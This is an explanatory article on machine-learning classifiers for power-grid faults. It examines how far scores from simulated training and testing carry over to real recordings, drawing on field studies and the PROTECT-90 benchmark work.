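# Power grid fault classifiers as a test case for AI trained and validated in simulation

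## Fault classifiers, simulators and the question of evidence

A power grid fault classifier is a machine-learning model that uses voltage and current measurements to detect faults on the network and identify their type. A fault is an unintended short circuit or a broken conductor. A short circuit can occur when an arc jumps from a wire to its steel tower, a tree grows into a line, or wind swings two wires together. For over a century, engineers have protected grids with devices whose rules they write by hand. Since about 2018, researchers have published a fast-growing number of machine-learning alternatives. They have trained and tested most of them on simulated waveforms, because recordings of real faults are scarce and rarely have reliable labels. Developers of robots, self-driving cars and medical imaging software also use simulation, and in each field someone has to decide how much to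 trust a good score in simulation when a wrong answer does damage.

### From short circuit to open breaker

High-voltage lines carry alternating current on three conductors, called phases. Many faults connect only one phase to the ground. Suppose lightning strikes a 100 km, 220 kV line at a point 30 km from a substation (the numbers are illustrative). The stroke ends almost at once, but it leaves an arc between one phase and the tower, and the grid feeds current into that arc.

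At the substation, instrument transformers scale the line's voltage and current down to levels that a relay can measure. When the relay detects a fault, it trips, meaning that it signals the line's circuit breaker to open. A common type, the distance relay, divides voltage by current to get an impedance. In normal service the phase is at 127 kV and carries 500 A, which gives 254 ohms. During the fault, the voltage at the substation drops to 48 kV and the current, corrected for the part that returns through the earth, rises to 4,000 A, so the impedance falls to 12 ohms. The line has 0.4 ohms per kilometre, so the fault is 30 km away. Engineers have set the relay to trip at once for any impedance under 32 ohms, which corresponds to a fault within the first 80% of the line.

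The relay needs roughly one cycle of the wave to make that estimate, which is 20 milliseconds on a 50 Hz grid. The breaker typically takes two or three more cycles to part its contacts and put out the arc between them, which dies as the current passes through zero. The relay and breaker at the far end of the line do the same. The fault is disconnected in less than a tenth of a second, and the breakers can often close again about a second later. If the first relay had failed to trip, relays at neighbouring substations would have tripped their own breakers after a deliberate delay of a few tenths of a second, disconnecting more of the network.

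Protection engineers want a relay to have both dependability, which means tripping when there is a fault, and security, which means not tripping when there is none. These goals conflict because a more sensitive setting catches more faults but also reacts to more harmless disturbances, such as the surge of current when a transformer switches on.

Missed trips and false trips also cause different harms. A missed trip leaves the short circuit in place, where it heats and strains equipment until slower backup protection clears it. A false trip disconnects healthy equipment and shifts the power it was carrying to neighbouring equipment. In its *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*, ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of the eastern United States, lists overheated equipment, low voltage and instability that ends in lost customer load among the possible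 results of protection errors. A single false trip may matter very little on a quiet day, but on a stressed grid it can come on top of one or two other failures.

Conventional protection makes both errors, and there are good counts of them. The industry calls them misoperations, a term that covers failing to trip, tripping late and tripping when not required. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *State of Reliability* (2025) lists 1,085 misoperations against 19,370 protection operations in 2024, or about 5.6 per hundred. Misoperations were also involved in 34 of that year's 60 reportable transmission events. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* reports that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category. Missed and slow trips are worse but rarer. They made up six of the 53 misoperations on the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Reliability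 and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026).

The 5.6 figure includes failures that a classifier could not prevent, so it is not the error rate that a learned model has to beat. NERC attributes 43% of the 2024 misoperations to human performance, above all to incorrect settings, and a classifier cannot correct wiring errors either. In the most serious 2024 case in ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), protection failed to disconnect a generator during a fault on a 345 kV connection because of an error that staff had left behind after work on the equipment. The failure could have wrecked the generator. The same assessment's "incorrect settings" category includes settings that were wrong because of inaccurate modelling. Hand-written protection therefore already depends on models of the grid, and sometimes fails because a model was inaccurate.

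### What a learned classifier would add

A distance relay infers the type of fault from which of its measuring elements respond. A learned classifier can directly identify the type and the phases involved. It can also estimate the location more precisely, which shortens the search along a line in rough country. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme by Tran that adds a small neural network to a conventional relay on a 118.5 km line in Vietnam. Trained on 2,136 simulated samples, the network cut the average location error from 0.92% to 0.42% of the line's length, an improvement of about 600 metres.

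A classifier could also use data from many substations at once, whereas a relay usually works from its own line. It could give early warning too, since a cracked insulator or a branch brushing a wire may cause small disturbances well before a full short circuit. Another reason for the interest is that thresholds engineers chose for large fault currents work less well near solar and battery plants and many wind farms. These feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters that limit their own current, so faults near them produce smaller and less predictable currents than faults near a conventional generator.

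The harm a mistake does depends on how the classifier is used. Mistakes do little harm when it sorts recordings after the event. If the model mislabels a file, an engineer can open it and correct the label, and the mistake wastes some time or makes a statistic slightly wrong.

Advising a control-room operator is more serious. When a line trips, the operator wants to know whether it can go back into service and where to send the crew. The operator has minutes to think and other instruments to consult, but a confident wrong answer could still lead them to re-energise a line that is still faulted. ReliabilityFirst already warns that utilities tend to restore equipment before diagnosing it properly. Early warning is about as serious, because false alarms lead to unnecessary inspections and missed faults leave the grid no less protected than before.

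Tripping a breaker is the use with the highest stakes. The model has tens of milliseconds to act, nobody can review its output, and a false trip or a missed fault directly affects the grid. The same model, with the same 3% error rate in testing, might be well worth using to sort files but unusable here.

### Why the waveforms are simulated

Faults are rare at any one place, and some types may never occur while a recorder is running. Utilities treat the recordings as confidential, often for legal reasons, and many have no archive that an outsider could search. A fault can also corrupt the data by disrupting communications or overflowing buffers. Labelling is slow because an expert may have to combine several sources to work out what happened and where. A simulator avoids all these problems. In an electromagnetic-transient simulation, which computes voltage and current in steps of microseconds,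 the researcher chooses the fault, so the label is correct by construction. *PROTECT-90* (2026), a public dataset of simulated high-voltage faults, supplies waveforms from eight measurement points for each case, along with the fault's type, location and starting time. A utility could not easily provide the same data for thousands of real faults.

The scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues shows how heavily the field relies on simulation. They screened 603 records and kept 119 studies from 2020 to 2024, of which only 16.0% used real-world data. This figure probably overstates the amount of testing on real faults, because the review's real datasets include sources such as transformer sensor logs and the text of alarm messages. Of the 19 studies that locate faults on transmission lines, one tested its method with physical hardware in the loop.

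The simulated tests also leave out many of the difficulties of a real grid. Many studies report near-perfect accuracy, but Oelhaf and colleagues find that most evaluations assume no noise, complete measurements and no delay, and that robustness to realistic disturbances is "rarely tested". Almost no studies examine the effect of missing data. Many datasets omit the background noise and switching events that a working relay has to ignore, so they provide little evidence about security. Outsiders can't easily check the results either, because 82.5% of the studies gave no access to their data, only 1.7% released code or models, and 52.1% did not state the sampling frequency, which is needed to reconstruct the input. About a quarter (23.5%) reported no performance measure beyond general statements of accuracy. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false trips from missed ones, and if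 one class of case dominates the test set, a model can score well by always giving the most common answer.

Published studies mostly lack the evidence needed to distinguish good models from bad ones, but this doesn't show that the models are bad.

### Four jobs for a simulator

"Validated in simulation" can mean several things, because a simulator can be used to generate a model's training data, choose between designs, estimate the model's performance, or justify its deployment. These uses require different degrees of realism.

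Training data need not be realistic, so long as the resulting model works on real cases. Roboticists even deliberately vary a simulator's parameters widely, a technique known as domain randomisation. For choosing between designs, the simulator must rank them correctly, but its scores can all be too high by a similar amount. Estimating performance is more demanding, because the score itself must be accurate, or off by a known amount. To justify deployment, a developer needs a sound estimate for one stated use and some reason to believe that the simulated cases leave out nothing that matters for that use.

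Conventional relays show that artificial tests can contribute to that last job. Before a utility installs a relay, the manufacturer type-tests it against common requirements, such as those in the international standard IEC 60255, usually by injecting artificial currents and voltages. These tests are good evidence partly because the relay follows a known principle. If it trips correctly at 12 ohms and at 31, an engineer has good grounds to expect the same at 20. With a trained network, the engineer has no such grounds by default. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, point out that learned protection has no established basis for testing or certification. They add that scores from different studies are hard to compare, since 99% on a simple radial feeder may be a lesser achievement than 90% on a harder network.

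The quantity that connects simulated scores to real ones is the sim-to-real gap, or sim-to-field gap when the real cases are grid recordings. It is the model's error rate on real cases minus its error rate on simulated ones:

gap = E_real − E_sim

A positive gap means that the simulation flattered the model. The gap can also be negative, if the simulated cases were harder than reality.

A low error in simulation does not show how large the gap between simulated and real error is. Suppose, as an invented example, that model A gets 50 of 10,000 simulated faults wrong, an error of 0.5%. Four fifths of real faults resemble the simulated ones, and A has the same 0.5% error on those. The remaining fifth involve something the simulator left out, perhaps a tree that conducts poorly, or a current transformer that saturates and distorts its reading. A gets 40% of these wrong. Its real error is then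 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.4%, and the gap is 7.9 percentage points. Model B has a higher simulated error, 2%, but gets only 10% of the unfamiliar faults wrong. If it also does equally well on simulated faults and the real ones that resemble them, its real error is 3.6% and its gap is 1.6 points.

| Model | Simulated error | Error on faults the simulator left out | Real error | Gap (percentage points) |
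|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 40% | 8.4% | 7.9 |
| B | 2.0% | 10% | 3.6% | 1.6 |

If p is the share of real faults that the simulator left out, e is the model's error on them, and the model does as well on the other real faults as it did in simulation, then the gap equals p × (e − E_sim). Running the simulator as it stands can't measure p or e, because both depend on faults it leaves out. Adding simulated cases only makes the estimate of simulated error more precise. With 10,000 cases, the statistical uncertainty on A's 0.5% is about 0.14 percentage points either way, and with a million it would be 0.014. Simulated scores also rank the models wrongly here, since anyone choosing by them would pick A, which makes more than twice as many real errors. A total error rate can also hide which kind of error accounts for the gap, since a model might have almost no gap on missed trips and a large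 one on false trips.

Gaps of this size do occur. Oelhaf and colleagues list a study in which Moloi and Davidson used a simulation of a South African feeder network to build a detector for faults that draw little current. The detector was 97.6% accurate on simulated data and 87.0% on experimental data, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. Yet when Ojetola and colleagues trained models on a simulated direct-current microgrid and tested them on data from a physical test bed, several of the models identified the fault type with 99% accuracy. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the simulated scores alone. Finding it took real measurements, and neither experimental data nor a test bed is equivalent to a working grid. The question for fault classifiers, as for other systems that developers train and test in simulation, is which of the four jobs simulation can be trusted to do, and on what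 evidence.

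## Grid classifiers tested on real recordings

Researchers rarely publish real-fault scores for classifiers built with the help of simulation. Three studies that report such scores used simulation in different ways. One, at a Dutch utility, used it to produce idealised training examples. Another, in the western United States, used it to add fault types that were rare in the recordings. The third, at three distribution substations, used it only to help choose the model's inputs.

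All three report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's calls of a given type that are right. Recall is the share of real cases of that type that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model finds every fault but half of its fault reports are wrong, it has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. When there are several fault types, researchers usually calculate these figures for each type and average them.

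### Ideal waveforms and Dutch recordings

The Dutch distribution company Alliander locates faults with an impedance calculation that depends on how many phases are involved. If that number is wrong, the location will be wrong too, and the control room may switch off the wrong section of the network. In *Supervised Learning for Fault Classification Using Hybrid Training Datasets*, Ranganathan, Tindemans and Provoost (2023) built a classifier to identify the number of phases. They used recordings from Alliander's substations, which sample voltage and current 4,000 times a second.

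The researchers calculated 36 features from each recording and kept the eight most useful, such as how the strengths of the three phase currents compare. They fed these into a support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes to leave the widest possible margin on either side. The synthetic faults were deliberately plain textbook examples of one-, two- and three-phase faults, in the same format as the recordings but without the distortions that real faults produce.

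A model trained only on synthetic faults had an F1 score of 84% on real faults, compared with 90% for one trained on recordings and 95% for one trained on both.

The two models had different test sets, so the 6-point difference between 84% and 90% may misstate how much accuracy is lost by training on ideal waveforms. The first model had never seen a recording, so Ranganathan and colleagues could test it on all the real faults. For the second, they trained on 85% of the recordings and tested on the remaining 15%. If that 15% was easier or harder than average, the difference is off by an unknown amount. Scoring both models on the same 15% would have given a clean comparison.

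They do not give the number of faults either, so the margin of error is unknown. If recall here means the overall share of faults classified correctly, the rise from 90% to 95% could reflect just one more correct classification in a test set of 20 faults (19 instead of 18), though many larger test sets would also fit these percentages.

The scores also cover only "stable" faults, whose waveforms are close enough to a sine wave. A separate set of rules filters out the rest. Ranganathan and colleagues tried these rules on 51 faults that Alliander's existing method had labelled unstable. The rules classed 10 as stable and 18 as unstable, and left 23 for an engineer to inspect. Filtering is sensible, since a control room is better off with no location than with a wrong one. But Ranganathan and colleagues describe stable faults as permanent faults that software can correctly classify by number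 of phases, so the test comes close to excluding hard cases by definition. The irregular faults presumably also resemble textbook waveforms least.

The gain from adding synthetic faults to the recordings is more interesting, because training data that differ from the test data often make a model worse. Ranganathan and colleagues suggest that the ideal synthetic cases served as clear reference points and enlarged a small training set. That seems plausible, but it's hard to rule out luck without the counts. They report scores only on real faults, so the study does not measure a sim-to-field gap in the strict sense.

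### Rare faults in the western United States

In *Line Faults Classification Using Machine Learning on Three Phase Voltages*, Otudi, Dokic and colleagues used 2016 and 2017 data from 38 phasor measurement units (PMUs) in the Western Interconnection, the synchronised grid that serves the western United States. A PMU reports time-stamped voltage and current magnitudes and angles tens of times a second. The task was to sort faults into seven types: three that connect a single phase to ground, three that involve a pair of phases, and one that involves all three.

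PMUs cover less than 5% of the grid's nodes, so most of the recorded faults happened far from a PMU. At that distance the currents barely changed, so the team used only voltages. *Use of Machine Learning on PMU Data for Transmission System Fault Analysis*, by Kezunovic, Obradovic and Hu, describes problems with the data from the three US interconnections. Some units lacked more than 60% of their key measurements, and some reported a frequency of exactly 60 Hz for long stretches, which does not happen on a live grid. In the western data, staff had entered event times by hand, so the researchers had to find the start of each fault by eye.

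The faults were also very unevenly distributed across types. Of 266 labelled field faults, 194 connected one phase to ground and only 14 involved all three phases. To balance the types, the team simulated 1,350 faults on a 14-node test grid, using a real-time simulator connected to four physical PMUs and eight software ones. They added enough simulated cases to bring each type up to 86. PSERC, an American university research centre for power systems, gives a similar reason for simulating events, saying that an incomplete training set can bias a model and leave it unprepared for major but infrequent events.

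Otudi and colleagues trained on 2016 data and tested on 2017 data. This is a better test than a random split, which could put faults from the same storm in both the training and test sets. With field recordings alone, all three algorithms they tried had an F1 of about 87%. With simulated faults added, the support vector machine reached 98.6% and the other two about 97.9%.

Otudi and colleagues do not give the size of the 2017 test set, but it can be inferred. They weight each type's recall by its number of events, so the average equals the share of all events classified correctly. That average is 91.03% without simulated data, and 97.93% or 98.62% with it. These figures match 132, 142 and 143 correct out of 145, and no other test set of up to 266 faults fits all three. Simulated data therefore probably reduced the errors from 13 to 2 for one algorithm and to 3 for the other two. That would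 leave 121 field faults for training, but the classes were balanced starting from all 266, so it is not quite clear which faults were used for training and which for testing.

Without simulated data, the three algorithms have identical recall, and their average precision is 7 or 8 points lower than their recall. These scores would fit a pattern in which the 13 errors were mostly the same faults for all three algorithms and belonged to one or two rare types that the models almost never named correctly. There may have been hardly any examples of those types in 2016. If so, the simulator made a modest but useful contribution by giving the models more of them.

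The labels are a bigger problem. For each two-second window, Otudi and colleagues measure how far each phase's voltage moved, average this over all the PMUs, and take the difference between each pair of phases. The classifier receives only six plus-or-minus signs derived from these differences. Three show which phase in each pair moved further. The other three come from comparing the ratios between the differences and show which two phases behaved alike. If phase A sags far more than B and C, the signs form a particular pattern, which a lookup table translates into "phase A to ground".

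The researchers also used the same six signs to assign some of the labels. The utilities had logged the affected phases for some events but only a general type for others. The researchers filled in the missing phases by inspecting the voltages and applying the table. Where a label came from the table, a model can score 100% by relearning the table, even if the table is wrong about what happened on the line. The model also has little else to learn, because the three differences always add up to zero, which rules out all but 24 combinations of signs, ignoring ties.

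It is hard to say how much this inflates the score. Otudi and colleagues report that the table separates the single-phase faults well but mislabels most of the others, so the labels for multi-phase faults must have come more from the logs and from inspection. But the inspectors looked at the same voltages that the classifier used, so the 98.6% partly measures agreement between two readings of the same data. Records from relays at the ends of the faulted line would have been a more independent check.

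### Using simulation only to choose the inputs

Kordowich, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Selection for Fault Prediction in Distribution Systems*, gave simulation a narrower role. Their model uses small disturbances in voltage and current to give early warning of faults, rather than classifying faults that have already happened. In one case, a conductor fell onto a wooden pole and eventually set it alight. Protection detected the fault only once the pole was burning, but signs of trouble had appeared in the measurements more than 32 hours earlier.

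For each hour of data, the model estimates the probability of a fault in the next seven days. An hour is labeled positive if a fault followed within seven days, based on relay operations. These labels do not depend on the model's input features, so this study avoids the circularity of the Western Interconnection study.

Field recordings contain few faults, so anyone who tries hundreds of designs on them will find one that does well by luck. Kordowich and colleagues therefore tested designs in simulation. They simulated 20,000 events of 17 kinds on a medium-voltage grid, including short circuits, brief self-extinguishing faults and the switching of motors and transformers, and randomly varied the grid's layout and parameters. They used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to identify the kind of event and whether it lay upstream or downstream of the measuring point.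 Starting with 1,556 candidate features, they removed the least useful one at a time and found that accuracy peaked with 374. They then trained the fault predictor only on field recordings because they expected a model trained in simulation to make many mistakes on real data.

This approach works only if the features that separate simulated events also reveal the early signs of real faults. To check, Kordowich and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of the features. For each subset, they trained one random forest on the simulated task and another on real recordings from one of the substations, Station A. Across the subsets, the correlation between simulated accuracy and field F1 was 0.92, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Roboticists use the same kind of correlation to judge their simulators and call it predictivity.

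This is the best evidence in the three studies that simulation can rank designs, but it is limited because all 1,000 subsets were tested on the same few faults at the same substation. Drawing more subsets would estimate the correlation for Station A more precisely, but would not show whether it holds at other substations. The field scores also come from cross-validation in time order, which Kordowich and colleagues consider unsuitable for their main test because most splits would cover only one season.

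The paper does not report how many features each subset contained. If some subsets were tiny and others large, scores in simulation and on real recordings would both tend to rise with size, and much of the correlation could simply reflect the benefit of more information. A high correlation across everything from useless to excellent sets also does not guarantee that simulation can distinguish a good set from a slightly better one, which is what a designer mostly needs. The correlation does not give the real error rate either, since a simulator that overstated every score by 30 points could still have a correlation of 1.

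For the main test, the model was trained on all 420 days from Station A plus the first half of the data from Station B, and tested on the second half from Station B. The same was done with Station C. A fault counts as predicted if the model's five-hour average probability rose above 0.5 in the three and a half days before it. An alarm counts as false if no fault follows within ten days. Overall precision, recall and F1 were all 0.80.

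Kordowich and colleagues don't state the number of test faults, but their figures for each station are consistent with five faults per station. Assuming that number, the results for the 374 features and two standard feature sets are as follows.

| Features | Faults predicted | Faults missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 chosen in simulation | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Frequency features | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
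| Wavelet features | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.59 |

The advantage of choosing features in simulation is thus two or three faults out of ten, with no difference in false alarms. With only ten faults, a recall of 80% is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The two false alarms in about 135 days of test data both occurred at Station C. The scoring may make the model look worse than it is, because lightning, animals and excavators cause some faults without any warning, and these still count as misses. Kordowich and colleagues warn that performance could be worse at other substations, especially on grids with a different type of earthing.

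### Models that learned only from simulation

A harder test of simulation is to train a model only on simulated data and then test it on real measurements. Alliander's 84% is one such result. The Western Interconnection team reported another in *Training Machine Learning Models with Simulated Data for Improved Line Fault Events* (Otudi, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023). They trained support vector machines on simulated faults from the 14-node test grid and tested them on one year of western field data. The F1 ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, depending on the number, voltage level and location of the simulated PMUs. Adding field recordings to the training data gave an F1 of 0.94.

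The best simulation-only model came close to that, which is impressive given that its training grid had 14 nodes and the real one has more than 20,000. But changing only the simulated set-up could shift the result by 14 points, and the researchers needed field data to discover this. On the Eastern Interconnection, where most labels do not identify the fault type, a model trained only on synthetic data was 77% accurate, though some of its apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

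A classifier for voltage sags showed a larger swing in accuracy. A sag is a brief drop in voltage, often caused by a fault elsewhere on the grid, and engineers sort sags into seven types by which phases drop and how their angles shift. The developers generated sine waves from the textbook formula for each type, without simulating a grid, and used them to train a recurrent neural network, a model that reads a signal step by step. Their first version did very well on synthetic signals but classified no more than half of the real ones correctly. After they revised both the network and the data, accuracy on real recordings reached about 90%.

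The developers tried to make the training signals more realistic by smoothing the abrupt start of each sag and varying the normal voltage. This helped the two smaller networks, but the best result came from the largest network trained on the unmodified signals.

There are several reasons for caution about the 90%, though, starting with the small sample of 47 real recordings. The developers left types B, E and F out of the total because each had at most two examples, and type G had none. They trained 12 combinations of network and dataset, saved several versions of each, and reported the version that did best on the real recordings. Using the same recordings to select the model and to test it makes the score too high by an unknown amount. The developers also gave credit when the network named the right type for a sag too mild to count as a disturbance under the labelling rules. The improvement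 from 50% may still be real, but a fresh set of recordings would probably give a lower figure than 90%.

*Event Classification for Field Measured Data* (2024), from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a neural network that separates faults from voltage sags at a solar inverter. The network was trained on synthetic events on a small test feeder, and the laboratory reports that it performed well on field measurements.

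A well-developed PMU classifier from the German research organisation Fraunhofer has no field result so far. Its developers designed it to learn from simulated data and then work on measurements, but they had no field measurements to test it on. They instead tested how it responds when the simulated test cases differ from the training cases. In *Influence of nuisance variables on the PMU-based disturbance classification*, Kummerow and Bretschneider (2023) simulated a 400 kV grid and trained several models to identify 54 disturbances, each defined by its type and location. They then changed one thing at a time.

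Adding measurement noise to the test data lowered the neural networks' accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points from their training scores. Changing generation and load lowered it far more: the models were trained on five operating states of the grid, and on two new ones their accuracy was 17 to 22 points below the training score. An older method's accuracy fell by 54 points, from 88% to 34%. The new states were not extreme, with conventional power plants producing 1,512 and 1,619 MW, against at most 1,355 MW in training. When Kummerow and Bretschneider used the original operating states but added 60 disturbances that were not in the training data, the best model's accuracy over all cases was 62.5%, even though it could reject unfamiliar cases.

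These drops all occurred in simulation, where the labels were perfect and the grid model was correct by construction. Kummerow and Bretschneider list errors in the grid model as a further problem but do not measure their effect. The figures are therefore not an estimate of the sim-to-field gap, but they do suggest that an ordinary change in operating conditions could cause a gap of 20 points even if the simulator were accurate.

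Noise may be the easier problem to fix. In *Robust disturbance classification in power transmission systems with denoising recurrent autoencoders*, Kummerow, Dirbas and colleagues (2022) first trained a network to recover clean signals from noisy ones, then trained it to classify disturbances. This method raised accuracy on noisy simulated test data from roughly 73–76% to 81–84%, and it worked about as well when the training and test noise had different statistical distributions. They too call for tests on real PMU data.

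### What made the easier cases easier

The models that did well on real data mostly had a coarse task in which the right answer depends little on the particular grid. If one phase touches the ground, its voltage usually falls more than the others, whether on a 14-node test grid, on the Western Interconnection or in a textbook formula. The six signs in the Western Interconnection study discard the size of each voltage drop, which depends on distance and grid strength, and keep only the comparison between phases, which a crude simulator can get right.

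The Fraunhofer models had to identify which line or power station had the fault. A fault's signals depend on how power is flowing at the time, so the same fault looks different when different plants are running. To provide good training examples for this task, a simulator would have to get the whole grid roughly right in the relevant operating state.

Two types of fault that are easy to separate in simulation are hard to tell apart in the Western Interconnection field data. When two phases touch each other and also the ground, the simulated voltages drop further in all three phases than when the two phases touch only each other. In the field recordings, noise, distance and the natural imbalance between phases blur this difference, so Otudi and colleagues merged the two cases into one class. If they had tested only in simulation, they could have kept the classes separate and reported an excellent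 score on a difference that their instruments could hardly detect in the field.

The voltage-sag classifier was also less accurate at determining whether a slight dip was large enough to count as a disturbance than at identifying the three sag types with enough examples, where it was nearly 100% accurate.

The choice of test cases also helped the classifiers, because in each test at least part of the hardest work was removed before they started. Alliander's filter removed irregular waveforms, and the sag classifier's developers left out the rarest types. In the Western Interconnection study, a separate model had already picked out the events.

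This explanation was made after the fact and rests on a few studies that differ in many ways. A much better test would be to train models for a coarse and a fine question on the same simulator and compare them on the same recordings, but nobody has done this.

### The four jobs after field testing

The evidence for simulation is strongest when it is used as a source of training data. In both studies that mixed simulated faults with recordings, training on the mixture gave better results than training on recordings alone. In the Western Interconnection study, this was true for all three algorithms. The gain probably depends on a shortage of real examples. A utility with a good archive may not need simulated faults, and *Data driven algorithm for disturbance classification in transmission systems* (2026) describes a method based entirely on real disturbance records from part of the French 110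 kV grid. Training on simulation alone can also work for coarse questions, but the sag classifier's first version and the spread from 0.78 to 0.92 show that substantial problems can go unnoticed until someone checks against field data.

The evidence that simulated scores can help choose between designs is encouraging but thin. It consists mainly of a correlation at one substation and a lead of two or three faults at two others, and it concerns the choice of features for a single type of model. The correlation doesn't show whether simulated scores can pick the better of two good classifiers.

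None of the studies supports using a simulated score to estimate real performance. Ranganathan and colleagues scored their models only on real faults. Kordowich and colleagues report scores on both simulated and real data, but for different tasks and on different scales. The clearest comparison comes from the first sag classifier, which did very well on synthetic signals but misclassified at least half of the real ones.

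None of the studies comes close to justifying deployment in a relay. Most of the field tests consist of faults and other disturbances that someone had already picked out, so they provide little or no evidence about security. The exception is the early-warning model, whose false alarms were counted over months of ordinary operation, but it works over days and would never trip a breaker. Alliander's classifier may already be good enough for sorting recordings, where an engineer can correct a mistake, judging by its score on Alliander's own faults.

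## What the best simulated benchmarks for grid protection show

Researchers can count false and missed trips separately over thousands of simulated cases, which was not possible in most of the field tests. The most careful work of this kind comes from a group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, whose members also wrote the scoping review that found few realistic tests. In 2026 the group published a dataset of simulated faults, a strict assessment of fault detectors, a benchmark covering four simulated grids, and a study of real recordings from France.

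### A simulated grid with 9,022 faults

The dataset, *PROTECT-90*, contains 9,022 simulated one-second episodes, each with one short circuit on a 90 kV grid in which pairs of parallel lines connect three substations. Across episodes, line lengths range from 10 to 60 km and fault resistances from 0.1 to 10 ohms, and the loads and the strength of the surrounding network vary similarly widely. This variation, called domain randomisation, is meant to help models carry over to real measurements.

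The data are cleaner than a real grid's in several ways. The voltages and currents come straight from the simulated lines, with no instrument transformers to distort them. The four fault types are about equally common, whereas nearly three quarters of the labelled faults in the Western Interconnection study connected one phase to ground. Most importantly, every episode contains a fault, so none shows a transformer switching on or a line returning to service without one.

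Some tasks on this dataset are now too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones. In *One-Cycle Fault Classification and Faulted-Line Identification on the PROTECT-90 Dataset*, Abukhousa, Qwbaiban and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network, which slides short filters along the waveform, to identify the fault type and the faulted line. With one cycle of data from all eight measuring points, it identified the line correctly in all 1,230 test episodes and the fault type in all but two. It was almost as accurate with a quarter of a cycle.

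When Abukhousa and colleagues gave the network only voltages, its accuracy at identifying the faulted line fell to 53%. Parallel lines end at the same substations, so they share the same voltages. A network with a different design did no better. The high scores therefore depend on having current measurements from across the grid. Each window also began at the known start of the fault, which made the task easier. The researchers did not attempt fault detection because the dataset has no fault-free class.

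### A fixed budget for false trips

Detection is the task that matters most for tripping a breaker. In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) partly made up for the missing class by using the parts of each episode before and after the fault as fault-free data. They compared three learned detectors, each of which makes a new decision every 2.5 ms from the latest 20 ms of waveform. The first applies boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to 304 calculated features. The second is a convolutional network that takes the raw waveforms as input. The simplest is logistic regression, which bases its decision on a weighted sum of the same 304 features.

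Each detector gives every window a score and trips if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of faults detected against the share of fault-free windows that cause a trip. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fault window scores higher than a randomly chosen fault-free one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three detectors had an AUC above 0.999.

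A relay, however, uses only one threshold. Oelhaf and colleagues therefore set a budget in advance, which allowed a false trip in at most one fault-free window in 1,000. On episodes that they had set aside for the purpose, they chose the threshold t as follows:

minimise missed-trip rate(t), subject to false-trip rate(t) ≤ 0.001

They then applied that threshold to new episodes. The average false-trip rates were between 0.078% and 0.092%, so the detectors were about equally secure, although the rates in some runs exceeded the budget by a factor of up to 1.9.

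| Detector | AUC | Missed trips once the fault has developed (% of windows) | Missed trips at fault onset (% of windows) | Episodes with a spurious signal after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 16.8% |

The AUCs of the trees and the logistic regression differ by only 0.0007, yet the logistic regression misses about 280 times as many windows once the fault has developed. AUC barely reflects this difference because the budget limits the detectors to false-trip rates from 0 to 0.001. That range is a thousandth of the ROC curve's width, so it can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. A detector that found no faults within the budget and every fault just beyond it would still have an AUC of 0.999.

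A detector that misses a fault in one window can still catch it in the next, 2.5 ms later. The trees and the convolutional network signalled every fault lasting at least 20 ms within 40 ms of its start, and the logistic regression did so for all but 0.23% of them. More seriously, in 11.1% of episodes the logistic regression dropped the signal while the fault was still present, compared with 0.31% for the trees and 0.17% for the network.

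All three detectors missed the most trips in the quarter of faults with the highest resistance. Simulated resistances stop at 10 ohms, so the dataset leaves out faults through poor conductors such as trees. The trend suggests that the detectors would do worse on those faults.

The assessment does not show that learned detectors beat conventional protection. It compares them with only one hand-written rule, which is based on current imbalance and missed 38% of fault windows. The rule could hardly respond to three-phase faults, which are balanced, and Oelhaf and colleagues do not present it as a stand-in for a complete relay.

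### How small window errors add up

All three detectors had false-trip rates below 0.1% per window, yet they gave at least one spurious signal after the fault in 11% to 17% of episodes. The main reason is that an episode contains many windows. If q is the false-trip rate per window, n is the number of windows, and errors are independent, then:

P(at least one false trip) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

For the trees, q was 0.138% after the fault ended and about 0.01% or less before it began. The published window counts imply that n was about 160 after the fault, which gives 20% in the formula. The measured figure was lower, at 11.3%, because neighbouring windows share seven eighths of their data and so their errors cluster. At 0.138%, 160 windows produce an average of 0.22 false trips per episode. If these all fall in 11.3% of episodes, each affected episode has about two.

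Requiring several positive windows in a row before tripping might therefore remove many of the spurious signals, though it would delay tripping by a few milliseconds. Oelhaf and colleagues suggest studying such rules but did not test them. They did test a stricter limit of one false trip in 10,000 windows. This reduced the trees' spurious signals to 1.6% of episodes, but raised their missed-trip rate from 0.007% to 0.195% and the logistic regression's to 16%.

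The group's earlier tests would mostly have missed this problem. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Fault Detection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for detecting three-phase faults, but used only the 80 ms before and after each fault began. Because the faults lasted up to 600 ms, this excluded most of the data from after they ended. *Controlled Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025) used the same window.

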